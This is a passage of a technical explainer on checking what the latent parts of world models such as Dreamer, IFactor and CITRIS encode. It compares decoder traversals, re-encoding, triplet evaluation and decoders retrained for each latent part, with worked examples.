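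Unlike a traversal, this test yields a number and needs no decoder, and both images come from the simulator, so no part of the latent state takes an invented value. It also showed that between a fifth and a quarter of the change still reached the groups that predict the reward, leakage that someone viewing a traversal might overlook. But Jha and colleagues did not test the other direction, whether reward-relevant content stays out of the irrelevant groups, and their training objective doesn't penalise it for being there.

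They also used the model for planning, with scores scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, against 0.175 for the original model, and 0.307 against 0.246 on six altered versions. With a changed background, its score rose from 0.088 to 0.175 in the cup task and from 0.087 to 0.316 in the finger task, the same two tasks in which the latents had kept most of the background separate. That separation may not explain the higher scores, because planning uses a different reward predictor, which takes all four groups as input, so a changed background can still affect it through the groups labelled irrelevant.

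## Why can the decoder trained with the model give a wrong picture?

A traversal shows how the shared decoder responds to a latent variable $s_i$, which can differ from what that variable contains. Its content depends on how well $s_i$ alone predicts a quantity $x$, such as the position of the car ahead:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{traversal:}\quad & D(s_i = v',\, s_{\text{rest}}) - D(s_i = v,\, s_{\text{rest}})\\
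\text{content:}\quad & R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x - \hat x(s_i))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\hat x(s_i)$ is the best prediction of $x$ from $s_i$ alone. Unlike the traversal, $R^2$ does not depend on the decoder or on the other variables.

How the decoded image changes when a variable is edited often matches the information that variable carries, but nothing in training ensures this. The image loss compares real images with images decoded from complete states that the encoder produced, and it has no term for edited states. A variable can therefore carry a lot of information even if editing it doesn't change the image. Editing a variable that the encoder hardly uses may also change the image, because the decoder returns an image for any input.

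### A copy that the decoder does not need

Suppose that a state stores the sideways position $x$ of the car ahead twice. Scale $x$ so that its variance is 1. One latent variable holds it exactly, $u = x$. Another holds it with some independent noise, $v = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.25. A linear decoder draws the car at $\hat x = a\,u + b\,v$, and its expected squared error is

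$$\mathbb{E}(x - \hat x)^2 = (1 - a - b)^2 + 0.25\, b^2.$$

This is zero only for $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the best decoder gives $v$ no weight. Anyone who traverses $v$ sees the car stay in place and would naturally conclude that $v$ has nothing to do with the car.

Without $u$, the best weight on $v$ is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, the expected error is $0.2^2 + 0.25 \times 0.8^2 = 0.2$, and $v$ alone explains 80 per cent of the variance of $x$. The decoder wasn't badly trained, because with $u$ available, any weight on $v$ would only have added noise to the picture.

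The failure is milder if both copies are equally noisy. With a noise variance of 0.25, the best weight for each copy is 4/9. Moving one copy by one unit then moves the car by 0.44 units, about half as far as it would with a decoder trained on that copy alone.

This matters most when the copies are in different parts of the state. If the policy receives the part containing $v$ but not the part containing $u$, the traversal suggests that the policy gets no information about the car, when it actually gets most of it. A new decoder trained on $v$ alone would recover the 80 per cent.

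The decoder may have given a wrong picture in the modified Cartpole. Traversing the pole's part of the learned state left the cart still, but when Liu and colleagues ran a regression from that part alone, it predicted the cart's position with an R² of 0.36. That part may weakly encode the cart's position, or the cart and pole may move together often enough for the pole's angle to partly predict it. The traversal would look the same in both cases.

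### Moving z while h keeps the old content

Dreamer's state has two parts, $h_t$ and $z_t$. The KL term penalises only detail in $z_t$ that $h_t$ does not predict, so $z_t$ can repeat what $h_t$ already predicts with almost no added penalty.

If $h_t$ holds the same car's position with an error of variance 0.01 and $z_t$ holds it with an independent error of variance 0.25, the best linear decoder gives $h_t$ a weight of 0.95 and $z_t$ a weight of 0.04. A traversal of $z_t$ over two standard deviations in each direction then moves the car by 0.17 units, which might be less than a pixel on a small image. A decoder with $z_t$ as its only input would move it by 3.6 units.

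A real decoder is nonlinear, and its reliance on the memory $h_t$ can vary from frame to frame. When a car suddenly pulls out of a side road, the memory contains nothing about it, so the decoder must use $z_t$. The same traversal could therefore move the car in the frame where it appears but leave it fixed ten frames later, after its position has entered the memory.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

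A traversal deliberately holds the other variables fixed, which can produce states that the encoder never would. If the wipers ran in every rainy recording, a row that switches them off in the rain requires an image that the decoder never had to produce in training.

In the example with two copies, suppose both are exact, so that $u = v = x$. Every pair of weights with $a + b = 1$ then reconstructs the training images perfectly, including $a = 2$ and $b = -1$. With those weights, raising $v$ by one unit moves the car one unit in the wrong direction. Ordinary training tends to favour smaller weights, so this reversal is unlikely, but the training images alone do not rule it out.

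In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE with two latent variables on points from a double helix, two strands that wind around each other in three dimensions. When they decoded the straight line between two encoded points, the decoded path jumped from one strand to the other twice. A curved path that stayed close to where the encoder puts real data followed the helix much better.

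Something similar happened with images from 3D-Shapes, a set of simple rendered scenes. Some points on the straight line between two encoded images decoded to scenes with blurry, unrealistic shadows. But unfamiliar states don't always decode badly. In the same model, two variables encoded the colour of the floor in ten tight clusters, and the decoder still produced sensible floors from points well outside those clusters.

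Readers may not be able to tell from the picture which case applies. A blurry shadow at least suggests that the picture is unreliable, but a sharp image of the car in the wrong lane looks like a finding about the state.

### Small objects and squared error

A ball of 3 by 3 pixels covers 27 of the 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 colour image, or 0.2 per cent. If the ball differs from the background by $c$ in each value, a decoder that leaves it out has a squared error of $27c^2$. A decoder that draws it in the wrong place, with no overlap, has an error of $54c^2$, because the pixels are wrong both where the ball should be and where it was drawn.

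The decoder therefore does better to omit the ball than to guess its position. When the latent state gives the position only roughly, the best output for each pixel is an average over the possibilities. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of twenty places, the average shows twenty balls at 5 per cent strength, too faint to notice. Even when the state contains the exact position, the decoder may learn to draw the ball only late in training, or never. The traversal then shows an unchanged background, and the variable that encodes the position appears to encode nothing.

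Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) encountered the same weakness in *CITRIS*. CITRIS learns from videos in which an outside event occasionally changes one property of the scene, such as an object's colour. The model uses a record of which property each event targeted to sort its latent variables by property. Lippe and colleagues note that VAEs can have difficulty with complex images when small details matter, so they built a second version, CITRIS-NF. It starts from an autoencoder trained only to compress and reconstruct images. They freeze this autoencoder, then train an invertible network to rearrange its latents by property.

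### The same variable in different frames

One variable's effect on the image can depend on the values of the others. Suppose the glare on the road is the product $s_1 s_2$, where $s_1$ is the brightness of the headlights and $s_2$ is the wetness of the road. Raising $s_1$ by one unit changes the glare by $s_2$, which is large in the rain and zero on a dry road. A traversal from a dry frame would therefore not reveal that the state encodes headlight brightness. A car hidden behind a lorry causes the same problem, since its position can change without changing any pixels.

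The problem is worse when a variable's meaning changes between frames than when, as in these examples, it has one meaning that the frame hides. Lippe and colleagues tested their model on rendered scenes of an object lit by a coloured spotlight. One of their comparison models, iVAE*, separated the object's position and the spotlight's rotation well but mixed up the spotlight's colour with other properties. They attributed this to the light looking different on different objects and backgrounds. A model that stores how the light looks in the image, instead of the spotlight's colour, can produce a clean row of colours from one starting frame and something else from the next.

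### More frames, both halves, observed values

The simplest check is to repeat the traversal from many starting frames. It helps to choose frames in which the object in question is visible and to record a number for each, such as the average pixel change. If this number varies widely between frames, the effect depends on context. The check cannot detect a redundant copy, because changing a variable with zero weight in the decoder changes no pixels in any frame. It also cannot show whether the state encodes a ball that the decoder never draws.

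Moving $h$ and $z$ together avoids the problem of old content remaining in the memory. This is fairly easy in IFactor, where a researcher can replace both halves of one part with values from another frame. Liu and colleagues supplied both halves when they trained new policies on single parts, so a traversal meant to describe what such a policy receives should also move both. Dreamer's memory has no named parts, and replacing all of $h$ and $z$ replaces the whole scene. A researcher can instead change some memory variables and let the dynamics predictor supply a matching $z$. The image then shows what the model predicts from the altered memory. Neither method detects a copy of the information in a part that wasn't moved.

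Leeb and colleagues draw each new value from those the encoder produces across the data, so every value has been observed before. The combination may still be new. For example, "wipers off" and "heavy rain" both occur in the recordings, but never together. A researcher could keep the combinations realistic by drawing replacements only from frames whose other latents resemble those of the starting frame. But if two variables always move together, neither can then change much while the other stays fixed, and the traversal shows little.

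Traversal steps can also be too small. During training, a VAE's decoder receives a slightly different random sample each time the same image comes up, but it is trained to output the same image every time. Leeb and colleagues point out that the decoder therefore learns to filter out this noise. A step smaller than the encoder's noise should leave the picture almost unchanged, whatever the variable contains.

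### Encoding the decoded image again

A person looking at a row of images can overlook small changes, and can't easily tell an unusual image from an impossible one. Leeb and colleagues use the encoder as the observer. They change a latent variable, decode the result, encode the decoded image, and check which latents have changed. Write $F$ for the encoder's average output, without its sampling noise, and $s^{(j)}$ for a state whose variable $j$ has received a new value. The response of variable $k$ is

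$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F_k(D(s^{(j)})) - F_k(D(s))\big)^2\Big].$$

Both terms pass through the decoder and the encoder, so a loss of detail that affects the edited and unedited images alike largely cancels out. Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have a mean squared difference of 2, so the factor ½ makes $M_{jj}$ close to 1 if the encoder fully recovers the change from the decoded image. If $M_{jj}$ is close to 0, the encoder cannot detect the change in the image.

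The off-diagonal entries are at least as useful as the diagonal ones. Suppose the noise in $v$ from the earlier example is the encoder's sampling noise. Changing $u$ moves the car in the decoded image, and encoding that image again gives the new position in both variables. Nothing in the image moves when $v$ changes.

| Variable changed | Response of $u$ | Response of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 1 |
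| $v$ | 0 | 0 |

The 1 in the top right corner shows that $v$ responds to $u$, which an empty variable would not do. The encoder therefore stores the car's position in $v$, even though the decoder doesn't use it there. Someone who looks only at the diagonal could miss this, because the entry for $v$ is 0. Leeb and colleagues say that a 0 there often means the variable has collapsed and carries no information. Re-encoding can thus expose a redundant copy that every traversal misses, but only if someone checks how $v$ responds to changes in other variables.

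Moving the cart in the image while keeping the pole's angle fixed could also help explain the R² of 0.36 in Cartpole. If this changes the part of the state that represents the pole, that part also encodes the cart's position. If it doesn't, correlation in the recordings is the better explanation.

Leeb and colleagues found a lopsided pattern of this sort in a model with 24 latent variables, trained on 3D-Shapes. Changing variable 20 had a clear effect on variable 4 after re-encoding, but changing variable 4 had no such effect on variable 20. The object's size in the image depended mainly on variable 20, but a measure based on how well each variable predicts each property had also linked size to variable 4.

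They regard that credit as a mistake caused by a spurious correlation, and they suspect that such mistakes lower the scores of good models. For a model with the same number of variables and the same $\beta$, the prediction-based disentanglement score was 0.67, while their own score, which relies on re-encoding, was 0.72. They are right to discount variable 4 if the goal is to control generated images, but the correlation is real information for anyone who wants to know what a policy could learn from that variable.

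Re-encoding can also help detect unfamiliar combinations. When an edit produces a state unlike any the encoder would output, decoding and re-encoding it tends to pull it back towards a familiar one, changing variables that the edit left alone. A large gap between the edited state and the re-encoded one suggests that the encoder and decoder are inconsistent in that region. A small gap is weaker evidence that the state is familiar. In the double-helix example, Leeb and colleagues found small gaps both where the data lay and at points that the round trip pushed neighbouring states away from, so they also had to check which way nearby states moved.

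However, checking with the encoder has its own weaknesses. If the decoder doesn't draw the ball, the encoder can't detect it in the image, and the check shows no change. If both networks associate an odd texture with rain, the change is fully preserved through decoding and re-encoding, but the human label is still wrong. Leeb and colleagues also warn that encoders can perform poorly on decoded images that differ from the training images. They tested on synthetic or small standard datasets, and their detailed maps of the latent space do not scale well to large models.

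In a recurrent model such as Dreamer, re-encoding a single edited image can update only $z_t$, while the memory $h_t$ still describes the unedited past. To test the memory, a researcher would have to edit and decode a whole sequence, then re-encode it from the start.

### Comparing the picture with a correct one

All the checks so far compare the model with itself. In a simulator, it is possible to do better and render the image that the decoder ought to have produced. Lippe and colleagues call their version triplet evaluation:

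1. Take two test images at random.
2. Render a third that combines their properties, for example the spotlight's rotation and the object's shape from one image and everything else from the other.
3. Encode the two original images and combine their latents in the same way.
4. Decode the combined state.
5. Compare the result with the rendered third image.

Lippe and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network to read the properties off an image, because pixel error gives little information about which property is wrong. They then measured the distance between the network's readings for the decoded image and the true values, where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance level. Blurry images could cause surprising mistakes if the network had learned to rely on sharp corners. Training it on images reconstructed by the autoencoder helped.

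The results below are for scenes with a teapot. The bottom row gives the reading network's own error, which sets a floor for the others. The R² column shows how well small networks predict each property from the latents assigned to it.

| Model | Horizontal position | One rotation angle | Spotlight colour | Background colour | Average distance | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
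| iVAE*, 32 variables | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| CITRIS-VAE | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| CITRIS-NF | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Reading network alone | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – |

The individual columns are more informative than the averages. iVAE* handled position and background colour about as well as CITRIS did, but its spotlight colour was more than halfway to chance. A version of CITRIS-VAE trained without one of its auxiliary losses had nearly the same R² as iVAE*, 0.79, but different faults. Its spotlight colour was fine, at 0.04, while its two rotation angles were at 0.62 and 0.66. Because the test pairs are random, triplet evaluation also covers many starting frames and unfamiliar combinations at once, and Lippe and colleagues used 10,000 triplets.

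A bad score can come from either the encoder or the decoder. With seven different objects instead of one teapot, CITRIS-VAE's rotation errors rose to 0.54 and 0.71, against 0.09 and 0.14 for CITRIS-NF. Lippe and colleagues attribute CITRIS-NF's advantage on rotations in the teapot results to the VAE's training, which has to weigh small differences in the image against the KL term. That trade-off could mean that the latents don't encode the angle, or that they do but the decoder fails to reproduce it in the image. The average R² also fell, to 0.89, so at least some of the loss probably occurred in the latents.

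A good score doesn't rule out a redundant copy. If $v$ is among the latents for some other property, the test doesn't swap it along with $u$, but the picture still comes out right because the decoder gives $v$ no weight. Lippe and colleagues saw a hint of this in their version of the video game Pong. The latents of CITRIS-NF shared slightly more information with the wrong properties than those of CITRIS-VAE did, with an average R² of 0.04 against 0.01, yet its triplet distance was slightly lower, 0.02 against 0.03. The differences are tiny, but they are in the direction we would expect from the example with $u$ and $v$.

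Like a traversal, the test is limited to what a still image can show, so a model could get every velocity wrong and still pass. To make the direction of the ball's motion visible in Pong, Lippe and colleagues added a fourth channel to each image, next to red, green and blue, that shows the ball where its velocity will carry it.

For a world model such as IFactor, a researcher could render the robot's pose from one episode in front of the background from another, and then swap the matching parts of the latent state, including the memory. The encoder would need the frames leading up to each image. The researcher would also have to decide in advance which part should hold the pose. That is a fair test of the model's labels, but a demanding one. It also requires a simulator, because recordings from a real car don't show one day's traffic in another day's weather.

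## How does retraining one decoder per part work?

Editing a second copy of the car's position will never reveal it if the shared decoder gives that copy no weight. Decoder retraining avoids this problem. A researcher trains a new decoder whose only input is the part being tested, so it can draw the car only from information in that part.

### The procedure

1. Train the world model as usual, then freeze the encoder and the transition model so that their weights stop changing.
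2. Run the frozen model over recorded episodes, and save the latent state of every frame together with its image. A recurrent model has to start from the first frame of each episode.
3. Set some whole episodes aside for testing.
4. Choose which parts, and which combinations of parts, to examine.
5. For each choice, train a new decoder from random weights to redraw the image from those latents alone.
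6. Decode frames from the episodes set aside, and compare them with the real images.

Gradients must not reach the encoder in step 5, because training would then push the missing information into the part, and the pictures would show a state that the agent never used. Saving the latents to disk first prevents this. Training the decoder separately also protects the agent's performance. *DINO-WM* (2024), a world model that plans with the features of a pretrained image encoder, trains its decoder independently of the transition model. Letting the decoder's error adjust the transition model too made performance worse.

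The test set has to be made up of whole episodes because neighbouring frames look almost the same. If frame 100 is in the training set and frame 101 is in the test set, a decoder that has memorised frame 100 will do well on both.

Most models have several vectors that could be decoded. *LePlanner* (2026), a controller for world models, decodes the 192 numbers that the transition model rolls forward, rather than an earlier output of the encoder. The equivalent for Dreamer is to give the decoder both $h_t$ and $z_t$. *LePlanner* also uses a separate decoder for each environment, because a decoder fits only one model's latent space and one dataset.

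It makes sense to use the same decoder architecture for every part. In IFactor's decoder for 64 by 64 images, one layer turns the latents into 1,024 numbers and four more layers enlarge these into an image. Only the first layer's size depends on the number of latents, so the later layers can have the same design for every part.

The decoder also has to train for long enough. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows reconstructions of one held-out image at successive stages of decoder training, and they keep getting closer to the original. A blurry reconstruction from an early stage may therefore mean only that the decoder needed more training.

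### The best picture is an average

Let $S$ be the chosen latents and $o$ the real image. Training looks for the decoder $D$ with the smallest mean squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \mathbb{E}\,\|o - D(S)\|^2.$$

Let $m(S) = \mathbb{E}[o \mid S]$ be the average of all images that occur with a given value of $S$. Adding and subtracting $m(S)$ inside the norm splits the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \mathbb{E}\,\|o - m(S)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|m(S) - D(S)\|^2.$$

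The cross term vanishes because, for any fixed $S$, the difference $o - m(S)$ averages to zero. The decoder doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero when $D(S) = m(S)$, so the best decoder outputs the average image given $S$. *Inverting Visual Representations* (2016), a paper on training networks to turn computer-vision features back into images, calls this average the expected pre-image.

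The average is sharp in the details that $S$ determines and blurred in the rest. For example, the ball from the previous section covers 27 pixel values and differs from the background by $c$ in each. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and $S$ contains no information about which side it is on.

| What the decoder draws | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No ball | $27c^2$ |
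| A full ball, always on the left | $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 54c^2 = 27c^2$ |
| A half-strength ball on each side | $54 \cdot (c/2)^2 = 13.5c^2$ |

The best picture shows two faint balls, although no real frame looked like that. If $S$ implies an 80 per cent chance that the ball is on the left, the best picture has a ball at 80 per cent strength on the left and one at 20 per cent on the right. For a simple object on a plain background, the strength of each faint copy is therefore the probability that the object is there.

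If a part encodes no information, its decoder still outputs an image, which is the average frame of the whole dataset. For a robot arm that swings around a fixed pivot, that average would include a faint smear around the pivot. A robot-like shape in the decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the part encodes the robot. The evidence is stronger if the decoded robot moves with the real one from frame to frame and is sharper than in the average frame.

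The average also includes everything $S$ predicts through correlation. If the driver turns up the music on fast roads, a decoder trained on the part that holds the volume would draw more motorway when the music is loud, even though that part doesn't store the road.

### From pixel error to information

Mutual information $I(S;o)$ is the standard measure of how much $S$ reveals about the image. It is the entropy of the image (its uncertainty) minus the entropy that remains once $S$ is known:

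$$I(S;o) = H(o) - H(o \mid S).$$

Nobody can compute this directly for camera images, but a decoder gives a lower bound. Suppose the decoder outputs a probability distribution $q(o \mid S)$ over images. Its expected log-likelihood is

$$
\mathbb{E}[\ln q(o \mid S)] = -H(o \mid S) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(o \mid S)\,\|\,q(o \mid S)\big) \le -H(o \mid S),
$$

because a KL divergence is never negative. Substituting this into the definition gives

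$$I(S;o) \ge H(o) + \mathbb{E}[\ln q(o \mid S)].$$

Liu and colleagues use the same inequality to derive IFactor's training objective, applying it to the reward as well as the image, and treat the entropy term as a constant. That term is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the decoder, so decoders tested on the same images can be ranked without it.

A decoder trained with squared error fits this scheme if we read its output as the centre of a Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ for every pixel value. Then

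$$\ln q(o \mid S) = -\frac{\|o - D(S)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

and a smaller error means a higher bound. The expectation has to come from unseen episodes. On its own training images, a decoder that had memorised them would score almost perfectly even if the latents were nothing more than arbitrary labels for the frames.

The bound is safer for ranking parts than for counting bits. In the ball example, suppose the pixel values have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $c$, and both decoders use $\sigma = c$. A part that stores the ball's side carries one bit (0.69 nats) of information about the image, while a part that stores nothing carries zero.

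| Part | True information | Bound from its decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the side | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Stores nothing | 0 nats | −6.06 nats |

Both bounds are correct, but they differ by 6.75 nats, about ten times the true difference. This entire gap comes from the extra squared error of $13.5c^2$, divided by $2c^2$. A Gaussian decoder can describe an image only as an average plus independent noise in each pixel. It cannot express "on the left or on the right", so its error is large whenever the position is uncertain. The difference between two decoders' bounds can therefore be far from the amount of extra information one part has over the other. Even the ranking of the parts holds only if the decoders are about equally close to the best possible ones.

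### The DeepMind Control tasks with distractors

Liu and colleagues retrained decoders for IFactor on variants of the DeepMind Control Suite that Wang and colleagues had built for Denoised MDP. The tasks are Reacher Easy, Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, in which a two-legged figure has to walk. Each comes in four versions:

- **Noiseless:** the original task.
- **Video background:** greyscale clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of online videos, replace the blue pixels behind the agent.
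- **Video background and noisy sensor:** the brightness of one patch of the video also shifts a sensor reading from which the environment computes the reward. The shift is the patch's average value minus 0.5.
- **Video background and jittering camera:** the whole image also drifts on a smooth random walk.

The same video falls into different categories in these versions. As a plain background, it is neither controllable nor reward-relevant. With the noisy sensor, it affects the reward, so Liu and colleagues classify it as reward-relevant but not controllable. The camera's drift is neither controllable nor reward-relevant.

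The agent falls into both reward-relevant categories, because its speeds are controllable within one step and some of its position is not. The two categories are hard to separate in practice because IFactor repeats each action for two simulation steps in these tasks, which is long enough for a force to start changing the position too.

Wang and colleagues had already inspected their Denoised MDP model and TIA on these variants by replaying recordings with one part frozen. With the jittering camera, the signal video from Denoised MDP showed only the robot's position, while TIA's still contained camera movement. With the noisy sensor, TIA failed to pick out any noise. The decoders that produced these videos were trained together with the models, so the videos could contain the errors described in the previous section.

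### IFactor's five decoders

Liu and colleagues trained five extra decoders, each to reconstruct the original image from a different selection of latents. They say they did this because retrained decoders can characterise precisely what each selection contains, which the original decoder used for latent traversal cannot. They don't explain the original decoder's limitations, but the redundant copy is an obvious one. The original decoder also needs all four parts as input, so viewing one part alone means inventing values for the other three.

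The table lists the five selections. The paper's text uses one symbol for two of them, but the labels beside its pictures are clear. The sizes include both memory and random variables, as in the policies that Liu and colleagues retrained on RoboDesk.

| Input of the decoder | Latent variables | What Liu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant ($s^{ar}$) | 140 | the agent's movement, but only partially |
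| All reward-relevant ($s^{r}$) | 280 | the agent's movement, precisely |
| Controllable, not reward-relevant ($s^{a\bar r}$) | 70 | no separate description |
| Neither ($s^{\bar a\bar r}$) | 70 | no separate description |
| All reward-irrelevant ($s^{\bar r}$) | 140 | no precise movement in Reacher and Cheetah; extra background in Walker |

They show pictures from three settings. The scores below are averages over three runs, and the policy received only $s^r$.

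| Setting | KL weight of relevant and irrelevant parts | Score | Score in the noiseless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Easy, video background | 1 and 0.25 | 963 | 924 |
| Cheetah Run, video and jittering camera | 1 and 0.25 | 418 | 874 |
| Walker Walk, video and noisy sensor | 2 and 0.25 | 701 | 966 |

In all three settings, Liu and colleagues switched off the extra training terms that estimate how much information each part contains about rewards and actions. The separation in the pictures therefore came from the model's structure and from the KL weights, which penalized storing information in the irrelevant parts four to eight times less.

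They conclude that $s^r$ contains enough for effective control and excludes other sources of noise. The decoder for $s^r$ is the most useful of the five, because its input is exactly what the policy receives. The pictures support the claim that $s^r$ contains enough for control, but only for the agent's pose. A running or walking agent also needs its speed, which a still image doesn't show. A researcher could check for speed by training the new decoder to draw two consecutive frames instead of one. The agent also scored less than half as much in the jittery Cheetah task as in the noiseless one, so the decoder can evidently draw the movement precisely even when the policy is much weaker.

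The average-image result makes the Cheetah picture harder to interpret. When the camera jitters, the cheetah's place in the image depends on both its pose and the camera's drift. If $s^r$ encoded the pose and nothing about the camera, the best decoder would average over all possible drifts and draw a slightly smeared cheetah. A perfectly sharp cheetah in exactly the right place in every frame would mean that $s^r$ also encoded the drift, which is supposed to be noise. A "precise" reconstruction could therefore be a sign that noise has leaked into $s^r$. Measuring how far the drawn cheetah is from the real one would help to check this, as would a probe for the camera's position. Liu and colleagues report no error figures for any of the five decoders, and they don't say whether the frames they show came from unseen episodes.

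In the noisy-sensor version of Walker, a decoder trained on the irrelevant parts of the state drew some of the background, which seems to contradict the paper's classification of the whole video as reward-relevant. That classification is probably too coarse, because only the average brightness of one patch affects the reward. The rest of the video is still irrelevant, so the model correctly stored it where storing information is lightly penalized. It is hard to tell from a picture whether $s^r$ also holds the patch's brightness, since that is a single number.

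For Reacher and Cheetah, the written description covers only the agent's movement. A decoder retrained on a reward-irrelevant part should fail to draw that movement precisely. This failure would be stronger evidence if the same decoder also drew the background well, because a poorly trained decoder would fail to draw the agent too.

### What a larger combination adds

None of the five decoders took only $s^{\bar a r}$, the reward-relevant variables that are not controllable, as input. We therefore have to infer what these variables contain by comparing the decoder for $s^{ar}$ with the decoder for $s^r$, which consists of $s^{ar}$ and $s^{\bar a r}$ together. The first decoder reconstructed the movement partially and the second reconstructed it precisely, so $s^{\bar a r}$ must supply information about the movement that $s^{ar}$ lacks.

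The general rule follows from the average-image result. Let $T$ contain everything in $S$ and some more variables. For the best possible decoders,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o - m(S)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|o - m(T)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|m(T) - m(S)\|^2.$$

The drop in error equals the average squared difference between the two decoded pictures, so subtracting one picture from the other gives a map of where the added variables matter. If that map is dark everywhere except around the agent's legs, the larger combination adds the position of the legs.

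In terms of information, the comparison measures $I(T \setminus S;\, o \mid S)$, which is what the added variables reveal to someone who already has $S$. This can differ a lot from what they reveal alone. Go back to the ball on the left or right, and let $u$ and $v$ be two latent variables that each take the value 0 or 1:

| What the variables store | Picture from $u$ | Picture from $v$ | Picture from both |
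|---|---|---|---|
| Both store the side | one sharp ball | one sharp ball | one sharp ball |
| Only $v$ stores the side | two faint balls | one sharp ball | one sharp ball |
| The ball is on the left if $u = v$ | two faint balls | two faint balls | one sharp ball |

In the top row, adding $v$ to $u$ changes nothing, but this does not mean that $v$ is empty. In the middle and bottom rows, adding $v$ brings the same improvement, but $v$ contains the side by itself only in the middle row. In the bottom row, each variable is useless without the other. The column for $v$ alone distinguishes these two cases.

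IFactor's experiment has no decoder trained on $s^{\bar a r}$ alone. The improvement from $s^{ar}$ to $s^r$ is consistent with $s^{\bar a r}$ holding nearly the whole pose and $s^{ar}$ holding a rough copy of some of it. It is also consistent with each part holding half the pose, such as one joint angle each. Adding a sixth decoder, trained on $s^{\bar a r}$, would help distinguish these two explanations.

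Four parts can be combined in 15 ways, but seven combinations would cover most questions: each part alone, the policy's input, everything the policy doesn't receive, and the whole state. The whole-state decoder gives an upper limit on what the others can be expected to reconstruct. If it can't reconstruct the ball, we can conclude little about the parts from the ball's absence in the other pictures.

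### Separate decoders in the papers of 2025 and 2026

The closest later relative of IFactor's experiment is *H-JEPA* (2026), which builds a world model with several stacked levels of latents. It freezes the trained model, encodes every frame of a held-out dataset and saves one latent per level. It then trains a small transformer to redraw the frame from a single latent, with squared error as the loss. This closely matches the procedure above, except that the parts are levels of a hierarchy and have no labels for control or reward. *H-JEPA* uses the decoder only for visualisation. For measurements, it trains probes at each level and reports their error relative to the variance of the probed quantity.

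*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the latent state of each object into a static part, for properties such as colour and shape, and a dynamic part, for position and velocity. It tests the two parts separately in a simple world of moving shapes, but uses linear probes instead of image decoders. The static part predicted colour and shape well, and the dynamic part predicted position and velocity well. Probes suit this split because they can check velocity directly. However, they detect only the properties researchers choose to test, whereas a decoded image can also reveal unexpected ones.

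In some models, each part has its own decoder from the start. The world model in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which serves robots with several cameras, cuts the predicted latent vector into one piece per camera and decodes each piece with its own network. Because these decoders are trained with the world model rather than afterward, the image loss also trains each piece to hold its camera's view. A good picture therefore confirms that the training worked, but doesn't show what the piece would have contained without that loss. One camera's piece may also hold information about another camera's view that its own decoder isn't trained to draw. To find out, a researcher would have to freeze the model and train a new decoder from one camera's piece to another camera's image.

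CausalDreamer would be a good model to test with a retrained decoder, because Jha and colleagues left open whether its two reward-irrelevant groups also contain reward-relevant information. A new decoder trained only on those groups could check this. In the ball-in-cup task, if the groups contain no such information, the decoder should draw the background well and the ball as a faint blur. A sharp ball that follows the real one would show that the groups do contain information the reward depends on.

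## How far can a retrained decoder be trusted?

A retrained decoder's picture can include things that the selected latents do not separately represent, and it can leave out things that they do contain. The first error can occur even with the best possible decoder, which outputs the average of all images that occur with a given value of the selected latents. That average depends on the recordings as well as on the latents. The second error can occur because real decoders fall short of the best possible one. The pictures may therefore be less precise than Liu and colleagues expected when they retrained IFactor's decoders to characterise what each selection of latents contains.

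### A pole drawn from the position of the cart

Suppose that one part of a Cartpole model holds the cart's position $c$ and nothing else. In the recordings, the pole's angle $\theta$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $c$, perhaps because the policy always drives the cart towards the side on which the pole leans. Scale both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of the angle and its expected error are then

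$$\hat\theta = 0.9\,c, \qquad \mathbb{E}(\theta - \hat\theta)^2 = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19.$$

The decoder can explain 81 per cent of the angle's variance, although this part of the state has no variable for the angle. The drawn pole swings with the real one, but slightly less far. It is a little blurred but sharper than the pole in the average frame. Most viewers would conclude that this part of the state encodes the pole.

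The exceptions in the recordings offer an easy check. When the cart is one standard deviation to the right, a decoder given only $c$ draws the pole leaning right, even in frames where the real pole leans left. If the drawn pole leans left in those frames too, the part must contain something about the angle itself. Such frames are scarce, making up only about 2 per cent of those with the cart at that position if the two variables follow a joint normal distribution.

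The pole's part of IFactor predicted the cart's position with an R² of 0.36. By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.6 between the cart's position and the pole's angle would be enough to produce that R².

A decoder can even draw an object about which the latents contain no information. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) added two grey boxes to a set of robot-arm tasks. The boxes wobble in every scene and affect nothing. Their model, LeWAM, learns without reconstructing images. In the Lift task, linear probes recovered nothing about the boxes from LeWAM's latents (R² of 0.00, against 0.81 for their reimplementation of Dreamer).

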